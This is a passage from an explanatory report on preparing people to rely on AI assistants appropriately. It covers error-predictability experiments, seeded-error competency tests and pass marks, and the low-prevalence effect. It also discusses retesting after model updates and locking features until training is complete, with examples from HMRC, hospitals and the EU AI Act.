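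They therefore measured error predictability, or how well users can tell in advance whether the AI will get a question right. Twenty people, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, read 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from the 2023 study, practised with feedback and went through the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009).

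This evidence is weaker than it appears, partly because no comparison group saw the questions twice without teaching. Also, five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants were supposed to recognise this. Their accuracy on these questions was 0% before teaching, when they had no descriptions to compare them with, and 63% afterwards. If the overall score includes these questions, they would have raised it by about 16 percentage points. The total improvement was 20 points for participants without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for those with one, which would leave little or no average improvement on the other 15 questions.

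This average combines large gains and large losses. Accuracy at predicting the AI's performance rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, both of which the descriptions covered. It fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, which they didn't cover. Stringham's team suggest that participants applied the lessons too broadly, and may have treated moral scenarios as sociology, where the AI was strong, and machine learning as mathematics, where it was weak. A lesson can therefore lead users to rely on the AI too much or too little for questions that only resemble the ones it covers.

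Error predictability is still worth measuring because it separates two problems with different remedies. Users who can't predict errors need better lessons. Users who can predict them but don't know the answer themselves need someone to ask or somewhere to look, which an organisation can provide. Predicting errors is only a step towards calibrated reliance, though. Participants in the 2021 experiment had the right rules in front of them but still often used the AI on the wrong topics. Predictions by topic are also coarse. A user who knows that an AI gets 60% of the questions on a topic right still can't tell which of its answers are correct.

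### Assistants with open-ended tasks

All these experiments used questions with a single right answer, and the language tasks also had topics that people could name. A request to summarise a hospital stay and draft a letter to the patient's family doctor, however, belongs to several groups at once. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that LLM output can be subjective. An error record is hard to compile when reviewers can't agree on what counts as an error.

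Sorting requests by subject may not work well either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that LLMs' performance varied widely between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. A lesson like "this model is good at medicine" would be unsafe if the model predicts one fact about a patient well and another badly.

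Some signs suggest that errors are more regular than this. *SciPredict* (2026) asked LLMs to predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models did better on questions that human experts considered easier and more feasible to predict. On 56 reasoning tasks in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), LLMs made broadly the same kinds of errors as people. Experts may therefore have a rough idea of where a model is weak before any training. Failures unlike human ones can also be easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at language, yet people know what to expect from them. They leave open how easily people can learn the less obvious error patterns of generative AI.

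For an open-ended assistant, sorting the statements in its output may be more practical than sorting the requests it receives. Suppose a hospital audits 200 AI summaries with 20 statements each. Of the 4,000 statements, 100 are wrong, including 30 of the 300 about medication changes. That group has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.11, far below the threshold of 0.5. If staff stopped using the assistant for medication changes, they would lose nine correct statements for every wrong one avoided. Checking every medication change against the chart instead would take an average of 1.5 checks per summary and could catch 30% of all errors, compared with about 7.5% for the same number of checks on random statements.

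The 2023 framework could include such a rule. Besides using or ignoring the AI, it has a third option, working with the AI's advice to reach a decision. Mozannar and colleagues left this option for future work. Users of assistants probably need it most often, and these experiments don't show whether onboarding can teach it.

A hospital would need to audit enough summaries to get reliable figures for each kind of statement, and to repeat the audit when the model changed. Auditors would also have to check the chart for facts the summary left out, such as an allergy, because omissions are not among the 4,000 statements.

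## What a competency test measures and how long a pass stays valid

After a hospital has found its assistant's errors and taught staff about them, it must decide who gets access. It could base that decision on a record that a clinician finished the course, a quiz on how AI works, the clinician's own rating of their competence, or a test with seeded errors. A completion record shows only that the clinician attended. The other three produce scores that vary between clinicians, so researchers can check whether clinicians with higher scores also make better decisions.

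### Self-ratings and quizzes

Self-ratings do badly on this check. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave 432 students in computing courses 14 short pieces of Python code and asked what each would print. A chatbot recommended an answer for each, and six of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Students followed 86% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 2% of the right ones. They responded appropriately to 61.8% of recommendations, barely better than the 57.1% they would have scored by accepting all 14.

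Before the task, the students had rated their understanding of AI systems and the limitations of those systems. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with appropriate reliance (r = 0.03), as were students' ratings of their programming knowledge (r = −0.04). Students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately (r = −0.42). But they rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how readily they had just followed the chatbot's advice.

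AI literacy did matter slightly, depending on students' level of trust. In the researchers' model, among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, appropriate reliance was about two percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. Among those whose trust was one standard deviation above average, the benefit disappeared. Perhaps people use what they know about AI's limitations only when they already have some doubts. A two-point difference is too small to use for deciding who gets access.

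People also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 American adults used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. On average they got 13 right and thought they had got 16.5 right. They had predicted 16 before starting, so working through the problems without feedback made them slightly more optimistic. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more (r = 0.21) and did no better on the problems. The correlation is small, but a gate that admits people who say they understand AI would tend to select those who overestimate themselves more. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, who could earn money by judging their performance accurately.

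Confidence in individual answers was only slightly more useful. Participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who supervised a coding agent were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. In the French workshop study by Clerc and colleagues, pupils' self-reports also did not predict their behaviour.

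A knowledge quiz avoids the problem of overconfidence, but knowing more may not make people steadily better at using AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, most participants saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 22% for people with the least knowledge of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. If they are right, a quiz with a low pass mark could admit people when they are most inclined to defer to AI.

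But the evidence for that curve is weak. The quiz had two questions, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both correctly. The curve also counts switches to right and wrong advice alike, so the top scorers may have been more discerning or just more stubborn.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up using the same aircraft task, examined responses to wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After statistical adjustment, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Neither background in AI nor accuracy on five practice aircraft predicted who would follow wrong advice.

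Membership in the trained group was therefore more informative than any individual score. The academy's training, which includes AI, may not explain the difference between the groups, because people who get into West Point differ from the public in many other ways, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often. Their trial counts suggest that this figure includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it is a poor measure of under-reliance.

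### Scores on seeded errors

A test with seeded errors comes closest to measuring the behaviour the hospital cares about. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such errors to measure over-reliance in 77 people who worked with a chatbot on three tasks. The chatbot's summary of a scientific article contained 11 planted false details, its advice for a trip to Copenhagen contained 20, and its ranking of items for surviving on the moon or in a desert was deliberately wrong. For the summary and the trip, a participant's score was the share of planted errors left in the finished work.

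A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, so the researchers could see which behaviors accompanied a bad score. In the trip task, people who relied on the chatbot too much tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. In the summary and trip tasks, people with low over-reliance typically read the instructions carefully at the start. In the survival task, some people with high over-reliance hesitated and questioned the chatbot but then adopted its answer anyway, so a follow-up question in a log is weak evidence that the user checked the answer.

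These patterns varied between tasks, and some came from fewer than ten people, so an organisation could not yet replace a test with a log of mouse movements. The scoring also favours very short summaries, which will repeat few of the planted errors even if the writer noticed none of them. A competency test can avoid this by having users mark each statement they think is wrong.

None of these studies followed people from a test into months of ordinary work. The argument for testing people with seeded errors is that the test involves nearly the same activity as the job, while the studies of self-ratings give evidence for doubting those ratings.

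### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose that a hospital's test contains 40 AI outputs, ten of them with one seeded error each, and that clinicians pass if they catch at least eight. If a clinician catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(pass) = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of catching exactly eight, exactly nine and all ten errors. The table compares this test with some alternatives.

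| Test | Passes among people who catch 60% of errors | Passes among people who catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors, pass mark 8 | 17% | 93% |
| 10 errors, pass mark 9 | 5% | 74% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 16 | 5% | 96% |
| 10 errors, pass mark 8, up to three attempts | 42% | More than 99% |

With one attempt, the test separates weak checkers from good ones fairly well. If half the staff catch 60% of errors and half catch 90%, about 15% of those who pass will be from the weaker half. Raising the pass mark to nine keeps out most weak checkers but also fails a quarter of the good ones. Doubling the number of errors instead keeps out just as many weak checkers and fails fewer good ones, but makes the test longer.

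A single test score measures an individual's ability less precisely than it seems to. Someone who catches eight errors out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). To tell whether a particular surgeon catches 80% or 90% of errors, an organisation would need a far longer test than most surgeons would accept.

Retakes undo much of the benefit. After three attempts, 42% of the weaker group would have passed, and those who passed would make up 30% of everyone with access. This assumes that each attempt uses new errors, since people can remember errors they have already seen.

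Very short quizzes are easier to pass by guessing. Someone who guesses on two questions with two options each has a one in four chance of passing. With unlimited retakes, that person needs four attempts on average and has a 94% chance of passing within ten, so the quiz delays people without keeping anyone out. This is relevant to quizzes in consumer products, such as the one Tesla gives drivers.

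The hypothetical test also needs a second condition, because a clinician who rejects all 40 outputs catches every error. The hospital could also fail anyone who rejects more than three of the 30 correct outputs, so that the test measures whether clinicians can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Rare errors at work

A quarter of the outputs in this test contain an error, but errors at work can be much rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites figures for AI-written clinical summaries, with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At that hallucination rate, a test would need about 680 cases to include ten hallucinations.

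People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues on visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experience doesn't prevent the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport security officers.

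In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that the effect comes mainly from a change in response bias. People remain about as good at distinguishing targets from other objects, but they need more evidence before they report one. They may also stop searching sooner, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that their attention drifts.

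A change in response bias alone could make a test result misleading. Suppose a clinician accepts 90% of the right statements in the test and 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 2.6. At work, where nearly every statement is right, the clinician becomes more reluctant to object and accepts 99% of the right ones. If d′ stays the same, the clinician will also accept about 41% of the wrong ones, so the share of errors caught falls from 90% to about 59%. Someone who caught errors at that rate in the invented test would have only a 15% chance of passing.

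The low-prevalence effect could be smaller for AI assistants, since the experiments mostly used images and many of them told people after each answer whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only with such feedback, probably because it showed people how rare the targets were. Users of AI assistants seldom get this feedback. It helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learn which assistant was usually right, but telling users hundreds of times that they were right could also teach them to stop looking for rare targets.

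A screener can see a gun in an X-ray image by looking in the right place, but a clinician reading a dose also has to open the chart to see that it is wrong. Clinicians will probably open the chart during a test because they know someone is watching for mistakes. They may not open it on a busy ward, and no one could tell that from their test score.

### Why a pass goes out of date

Even a good test measures only one person's performance with one model on one day. People forget what they learned, but the school and consulting experiments tested participants within two days of teaching, so their results can't be used to choose between a six-month and a two-year renewal period. People may also forget some things sooner than others. A clinician could lose the habit of looking for invented procedures but still remember that the assistant produces them.

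Using an assistant might also weaken the skills people need to check it. The most direct evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which reports a month-long experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

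The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. When they judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The drop came almost entirely from fake items, and accuracy on real ones barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because simply calling more items real should have raised their accuracy on the real ones.

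It is much less clear whether they lost a lasting skill. A lasting loss should also have lowered accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot. That accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger drop. They had no comparison group that did the same task without AI, and participants used the chatbot in only three sessions, so the experiment can't show what a year of daily use would do.

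Participants' impressions were again unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot false information, although the group's unaided accuracy had not improved. A renewal test could check for lost skills by including a few cases that clinicians solve without the assistant.

A model update can immediately make a pass out of date. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the cases where the AI had failed, though some may have noticed the failure and said nothing. Potts and Sudhof then replaced the chatbots' replies, which dated from around 2024, with replies from three newer models. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible in this way, and the mix of failure types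 seemed stable.

If the same is true of a hospital's assistant, lessons about kinds of error, such as omissions, should stay useful longer than lessons about a model's weak topics. But people may give better models harder work, which replies to old messages can't show. Errors also become rarer as a model improves, so staff who passed a test on the old model may catch a smaller share of the new one's errors, even if those errors look familiar.

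### When to test again

An organisation can set a fixed renewal date, retest people after an update, or place occasional seeded errors in their everyday work.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed renewal date | Forgetting and lost skills | A model change between dates | Staff time, even when nothing has changed |
| Retest after an update | Trouble with the new model's errors | Gradual decline between updates | A new audit of the model's errors |
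| Seeded errors during work | Poor checking under normal conditions | Kinds of error that nobody has seeded | Interruptions, and the risk that a seeded error causes harm |

A fixed expiry date is the simplest to administer, but any interval is a guess. Retesting everyone after every update would be expensive and often pointless. A hospital could first run the cases from its last audit through the new model. If the model makes the same kinds of errors at a similar rate, a short notice to staff may be enough. If it starts to make a new kind of error, such as confusing two patients in one summary, staff need a lesson and a test on that error.

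Airport security already uses the third method. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the added image learns at once that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

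Seeding may also improve detection directly. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained one. When the researchers added 50 images that all contained a T, with feedback after each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms remained rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra images helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback wasn't the main cause.

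However, when students had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added images. As with failure training, a hospital would therefore need to seed omissions as well as hallucinations, especially as omissions were more than twice as common in the figures *Flow-by-Flow* cites.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, in earlier research, short bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people detected no more in a simulated screening task when known targets were added than when two people screened each image. A second reader may therefore be a better use of money for the most dangerous outputs.

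How often to seed errors depends on the purpose. Counting the extra images the researchers added, 25% of the images the students saw contained a target, and a clinician would hardly tolerate seeded errors that often. One seeded error per clinician per week is more realistic, but it may be too few to make anyone more alert, and collecting as many results for one clinician as the entrance test provides would take ten weeks. But across 100 clinicians, it would yield 100 results a week, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about eight percentage points. The hospital could notice within weeks that an update had made the whole staff less careful, but would need much longer to identify one careless person.

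A seeded error in a medical record is also more dangerous than a fictitious gun in a suitcase. If a clinician believes a false dose and mentions it to a colleague, the software can't correct what the colleague heard. The hospital could reduce this risk by using copies of old charts, or by revealing the error as soon as the clinician accepts the summary and before any order goes out. If the assistant can act by itself, the system would have to block the seeded action even if the user approved it.

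Poor results on seeded errors could lead to further training and a full retest, so most staff would not have to retake the test every year. A fixed renewal date would still be useful for people who use the assistant only a few times a year, since they would see too few seeded errors to reveal a decline.

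## How organisations and products lock features until training is complete

Software designers locked features for beginners long before AI assistants existed. In the early 1980s, John Carroll and colleagues at IBM built a restricted version of a commercial word processor for first-time users. Users could create, revise and print documents, but the software blocked the seven or eight most damaging mistakes, which the team had identified by watching new users.

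### The training-wheels word processor

Carroll (1983) explains in *Presentation and Form in User Interface Architecture* that the training system's menus looked the same as those in the full version. A learner who picked a blocked option saw a message that it was not available on the training system, and could then choose something else. In the full version, the same choice would have started the real function and usually led to trouble.

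Carroll and Carrithers (1984), in *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, report that the restricted version made learning more efficient in two experiments, one in which people learned by trying things out and one in which they learned "by the book". By Carroll's figures, learners on the restricted version reached the typing screen in less than half the time that the best group on the full version needed. By the end, they could type and print a simple letter more than twice as fast. They also did better on a test of how the system worked.

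Some of this is unsurprising, because the restricted version blocked errors that learners on the full version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from. But people using the restricted version also seem to have learned something from it. The share of time they spent on errors fell almost 50% more than it did for learners on the full version, and over 90% of this improvement came from errors that the restricted version did not block.

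Carroll's conclusion that punishing users for mistakes has no useful role in software goes further than the experiments support. Learners on the full version suffered for their mistakes in a confusing way, because one error led to others that could hide it. Learners on the restricted version found out at once which choice was wrong. Together with the results of the Berlin failure training, this suggests that people learn well from mistakes that are safe and obvious.

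The most important question about a feature lock is what people do once the features are unlocked. Carroll left this open in 1983, because the team had examined only one case of users moving to the full system and had told those users when to switch. Catrambone and Carroll (1987) tested the move directly in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*. People who had trained on the restricted version were better at advanced editing on the full system than people who had trained on the full system.

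These results apply to some AI features much better than to others. The word processor's users made errors by choosing the wrong option, so removing the option prevented the error. An AI assistant can invent a fact while answering a question, which is its most basic function, so designers can't block that error without taking away the tool.

Actions are a closer match. A beginner's version of an assistant could draft a message, show the recipient it had picked, and display a notice that sending is not yet available. If it picked the wrong patient, the user would see the mistake and the patient would receive nothing. The 1980s experiments are a reason to try this, but they don't prove it would work. The word processor responded to a command the same way every time, so a learner who understood a mistake once could avoid it afterwards, whereas an assistant may pick the right recipient 50 times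 and then the wrong one.

### What the gate holds back

An organisation can lock a whole AI tool, its access to internal files, or its ability to act for the user. Each choice leaves untrained users exposed to different errors.

| What the gate locks | What untrained users can do | Errors they can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tool | Nothing with this tool | None here, though they may turn to another chatbot |
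| Access to the organisation's files | Ask questions and draft text | Invented facts in answers and drafts |
| Actions on the user's behalf | Ask questions, summarise files and draft text | Invented facts, and mistakes or omissions in summaries |

The hospital gates described earlier, for ChatEHR, Scout and the radiology platform, lock the whole tool. This suits tools that summarise patient records, because the summary itself is dangerous. None of the figures from these hospitals shows that the gates reduced errors.

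In October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, began issuing licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Excel and Outlook. Staff had to take a 90-minute course before HMRC enabled their licence, according to Horton (2025) in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*. HMRC (2025) also states on its course page that nobody can get a full licence without completing the course. The rule doesn't cover Copilot Chat, a more limited chatbot that comes as standard with Microsoft 365.

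The licensed version can also draw on an employee's documents, spreadsheets, calendar and meeting transcripts. Simon Price, HMRC's director of insight, AI and innovation, stressed that it does not let employees see anything they couldn't already open, and that its answers come with citations.

Employees without training are still allowed to use Copilot Chat, which can also make things up, so the lock doesn't fully cover the risk of invented facts. An answer from the licensed version that cites an internal document may even be easier to check. But access to files allows a kind of over-reliance that a simple chatbot doesn't, because an employee can ask for a summary of 40 documents and never read any of them.

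Cost may explain where organisations place the lock better than the risk of user error does. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Training People to Use Microsoft 365 Copilot Effectively* (2025) puts the list price of HMRC's planned 50,000 licences at $18 million a year, or $360 each. An employer paying this much has good reason to make sure people know how to use the product, but a course with that purpose will spend most of its time on getting value from the tool.

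HMRC's course seems to mix general instruction on Copilot with training on its risks. Office 365 for IT Pros lists four modules: 30 minutes on AI and Copilot in general, 20 on how to open Copilot, 15 on writing prompts, and 15 on security and hallucinations together. Less than a fifth of the listed 80 minutes therefore covers the risks that a competency gate is supposed to address. The mix resembles the BCG consultants' session, which did not help them on the task where GPT-4 was misleading, though AI is rarely that misleading in everyday office work.

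HMRC has published attendance figures but does not appear to have published data on how the course affected errors. More than 2,000 people finished the course in the first 24 hours. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reports that HMRC had given Copilot training to 25,549 of its 72,258 employees by December 2025, according to figures a software company obtained through a freedom of information request.

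HMRC also ran a trial that randomly allocated 3,000 Copilot licences. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of 2–3% of the working week and does not mention errors. Even with error counts, comparing staff with and without licences would show the effect of having Copilot. To measure the course's effect, HMRC would have to compare licensed staff who had taken it with licensed staff who had not.

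Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* quotes Price as writing that some of the mistakes colleagues had cited against AI were hilarious and some were scary, but that following responsible AI principles would have prevented them. Following the principles may well prevent such mistakes, but people can know a principle and not follow it, like the Louisiana lawyer who filed made-up quotations.

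The Matanuska-Susitna Borough, a local government in Alaska, has a similar requirement with a longer course. Employees who want the paid version of Copilot must complete two to three hours of online modules on Microsoft's training site and submit a certificate or confirmation email as proof, according to Mat-Su Borough's *Microsoft Copilot Office 365 Training*. Everyone can use Copilot Chat, for which the borough recommends training but doesn't require it.

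The borough's list of what employees will learn covers prompts, building agents (versions of the assistant set up for a particular job), Copilot's features, responsible use and data privacy. The list doesn't include finding errors in the output, though this may come up under responsible use. Employees build agents in Copilot Chat during one of the required modules, so at least some agent features are available before they finish the course. Like HMRC, the borough doesn't appear to have published any findings on whether its training affects errors.

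Leaving the limited version open lets people do simple work and gives them something to practise on during the course, as Carroll's learners had. But this practice prepares them for the locked version only if the two versions fail in similar ways. An employee who has learned to check a chatbot's claims on the web has not practised noticing that a summary of 60 emails left out an important one.

### What opens the gate

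HMRC and the borough both unlock access when an employee completes a course. A completion record is easy to produce and hard to dispute, and the organisation can point to it if an untrained employee's mistake leads to a complaint. But it is weak evidence of skill. A test with seeded errors provides better evidence, though it takes work to build.

Supervised use is another option, familiar from medicine and learner driving. A new user works with the real tool while an experienced colleague reviews the results. This has the advantage of taking place on the job, where users face both time pressure and the low-prevalence effect. However, the assistant may make no errors during the supervised period. If 5% of its summaries contain an error and a supervisor reviews a clinician's first 20, the supervisor can expect to see one error, but 36% of clinicians would meet none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Those clinicians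 would complete their supervision without anyone learning whether they can catch a mistake.

The supervisor can still usefully check whether the clinician opens the chart, but some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and missed the contradiction anyway. A sensible compromise would be to put a few seeded errors among the supervised cases. The supervisor could then stop any of them from reaching a patient, which is the main danger of seeding errors in ordinary work.

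A gate can combine these conditions by using a different one for each level of access. Completing a course could unlock summaries, passing a test with seeded errors could unlock a whole patient record, and a period of supervised use could unlock sending messages. Carroll recommended a similar design for software in general, in which a program has a core that is useful by itself and further layers that a designer can switch on or off, so that changing the settings moves someone up or down a level.

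### What closes it again

HMRC doesn't seem to require users to repeat its Copilot training to keep their access. The course badge does not expire, although the course page warns that Microsoft updates Copilot continuously and that some content may show earlier features.

The product changed quickly after the course began. Office 365 for IT Pros lists five changes that Microsoft announced or updated between 25 November and 15 December 2025, weeks after the first HMRC staff had qualified. One let users choose how much reasoning the model applies to a prompt, and another let them schedule prompts to run automatically. Scheduling a prompt differs from asking a question and reading the reply because the output may arrive when the user is thinking about something else. An October lesson could not have covered scheduling unless HMRC had updated the course in advance.

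*HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) reports that by April 2026 HMRC was preparing to add agents. According to Claw Times, which quotes HMRC's chief AI officer, James Mitton, from the same conference, these agents were for Copilot Chat and for the entire organisation. If so, some of the more powerful features were due to arrive in the version that staff can use without taking the course. HMRC may have added training or other safeguards for agents, but the example still shows a general problem with tying a training requirement to a product name or licence. Microsoft decides which features belong to which version and can move a feature from the version that requires training to the one that doesn't.

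An organisation can avoid this by locking each feature separately. When a new feature arrives, the administrator leaves it off, decides how risky it is, and switches it on for people who have had a lesson on it. Scheduled prompts might need only a five-minute lesson, while agents that send messages might need a test.

An organisation can lock a high-risk feature without taking away the whole tool. For example, a clinician who fails to catch seeded errors could lose the ability to send messages but still draft them. This limits the harm from the clinician's next mistake and lets the clinician practise before a retest. It should also make managers more willing to use the rule, since removing an assistant that someone depends on for the day's work is drastic.

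### Courses that leave the tool open

Many organisations offer or require training without making the tool wait for it.

| Organisation | Training | What the tool waits for |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC | 90-minute course | Full Copilot licence waits for the course |
| Mat-Su Borough | 2–3 hours of modules | Paid Copilot licence waits for the modules |
| Police in England and Wales | 10-minute course on offer | No lock announced |
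| University of Manchester | 20-minute course, required of all staff | No lock announced |
| NHS England | "Extensive" programme promised | No lock announced |

The police course takes about ten minutes and has the motto "Use. Check. Own.", according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI*. It teaches officers that Copilot's output can be wrong, incomplete, out of date or biased, and to check content by considering its source, sense and impact. Officers can use Copilot through a national agreement with Microsoft. The college says the course is available to them but doesn't mention locking Copilot until they complete it, though individual forces could still do so.

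Police forces also bar officers, trained or not, from using Copilot to create, review or edit material that forms part of the evidence in a case, unless the force has specifically approved it. This rule is narrower than a lock on the whole tool and targets the use in which an error would do most harm. But it depends on officers remembering and obeying it, whereas software can block a feature for someone who has forgotten the rule.

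Staff at the University of Manchester must take a general AI course that does not cover any specific tool (University of Manchester, 2026). The university is separately giving Copilot to all staff and students, with training specific to Copilot. *Microsoft 365 Copilot early adopter learning cohort now underway* describes 1,100 staff who were beginning to receive access and training together from 13 April. NHS England plans to give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and support staff within a year, including 200,000 in the first six months. TechRadar's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* reports a promise of training but mentions no requirement that staff finish it before getting access.

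These schemes differ from HMRC's mainly in timing. A lock prevents people from using the feature before the course, while a mandatory course without a lock may leave weeks in which they form habits and first impressions. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that first impressions matter, since people deferred heavily to GPT-5 before it had any track record. But a lock can't improve the course itself, so locking Copilot until an officer has had ten minutes of advice would not help the officer catch an error if the advice is ineffective.

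Requiring training changes who uses the tool. People who dislike training or have no time for it won't get access. If they would have been careless users, errors will fall even if the course teaches nothing, and the organisation may wrongly credit the course. If they are the busiest staff, some of the people the tool could help most won't use it.

A large organisation could measure the lock's effect separately from the course's. NHS England, for example, will bring in staff over a year and could randomly assign wards to take the course either before getting access or within a month afterwards. Testing both groups with seeded errors at one month and six months would show whether the order mattered. If the groups did equally well, the lock would inconvenience staff without benefit. If the group that trained first did better only at one month, the lock would be worthwhile for features where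 a single early mistake could be disastrous.

### Warnings and consent in consumer products

Consumer products reach people who have no employer to send them on a course. One example is the British government's chatbot for questions about public services. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot reached 90% accuracy in final testing, is labelled experimental, and warns users throughout that AI can make mistakes. Each answer links to the official guidance and encourages users to check it. The article does not mention a course or quiz.

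Where the government is worried about errors, it withholds the feature from everyone. The chatbot doesn't offer translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. It is also designed to avoid direct financial or legal advice when a question is complex or depends on personal circumstances. Unlike a competency gate, which opens a feature once the user's skill has improved, this approach keeps the feature closed until the system improves. That is reasonable when users have no practical way to check the output, such as a translated answer whose original they can't read.

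Which? also found a correct answer that could mislead. When asked whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot said they don't, which is correct because tax starts just above that figure. A user could wrongly conclude that a slightly higher salary is also tax-free. Telling people that AI makes mistakes does not prepare them for correct answers that mislead.

Before it starts, an assistant that acts for the user could show a consent screen that describes the risks and has a button to accept them. The screen shows that the user had the chance to read a warning, and it may shift some responsibility to the user. Anyone can press the button, so the screen is not a competency gate. Users may also still trust the assistant a lot after reading the warning, as participants did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

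A consent screen for each action is more useful than a single one at the start, if it shows something the user can check. For example, "Send this message to John Smith, born 1956?" can help a clinician notice the wrong patient in a way that "I understand that AI can make mistakes" cannot. Consumer companies can require more than consent. Some carmakers make drivers complete a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on a driver assistance system.

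### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duty to train people who use AI. It applies to providers, which develop or sell AI systems, and to deployers, which use them in their work, such as a hospital with an AI assistant. HMRC and the Alaskan borough are outside the EU, so they adopted their training gates by local choice, not to comply with the Act.

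Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of" AI literacy, taking into account their staff's knowledge and experience, the system's context of use, and the people it affects. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

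The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for the change: stakeholders had reported that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it created an extra burden, especially for smaller companies. That is a fair concern for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but the change leaves a hospital with the same weak general duty.

Article 4 therefore does not require organisations to test employees or to lock features until training is complete, and it did not before the Omnibus either. In questions and answers on the original wording, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, states that the article did not oblige employers to measure what their employees know about AI. Under the new wording, an employer could comply by running a course that all employees attended, even if none of them learned anything, provided that the course was a genuine measure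 to support literacy.

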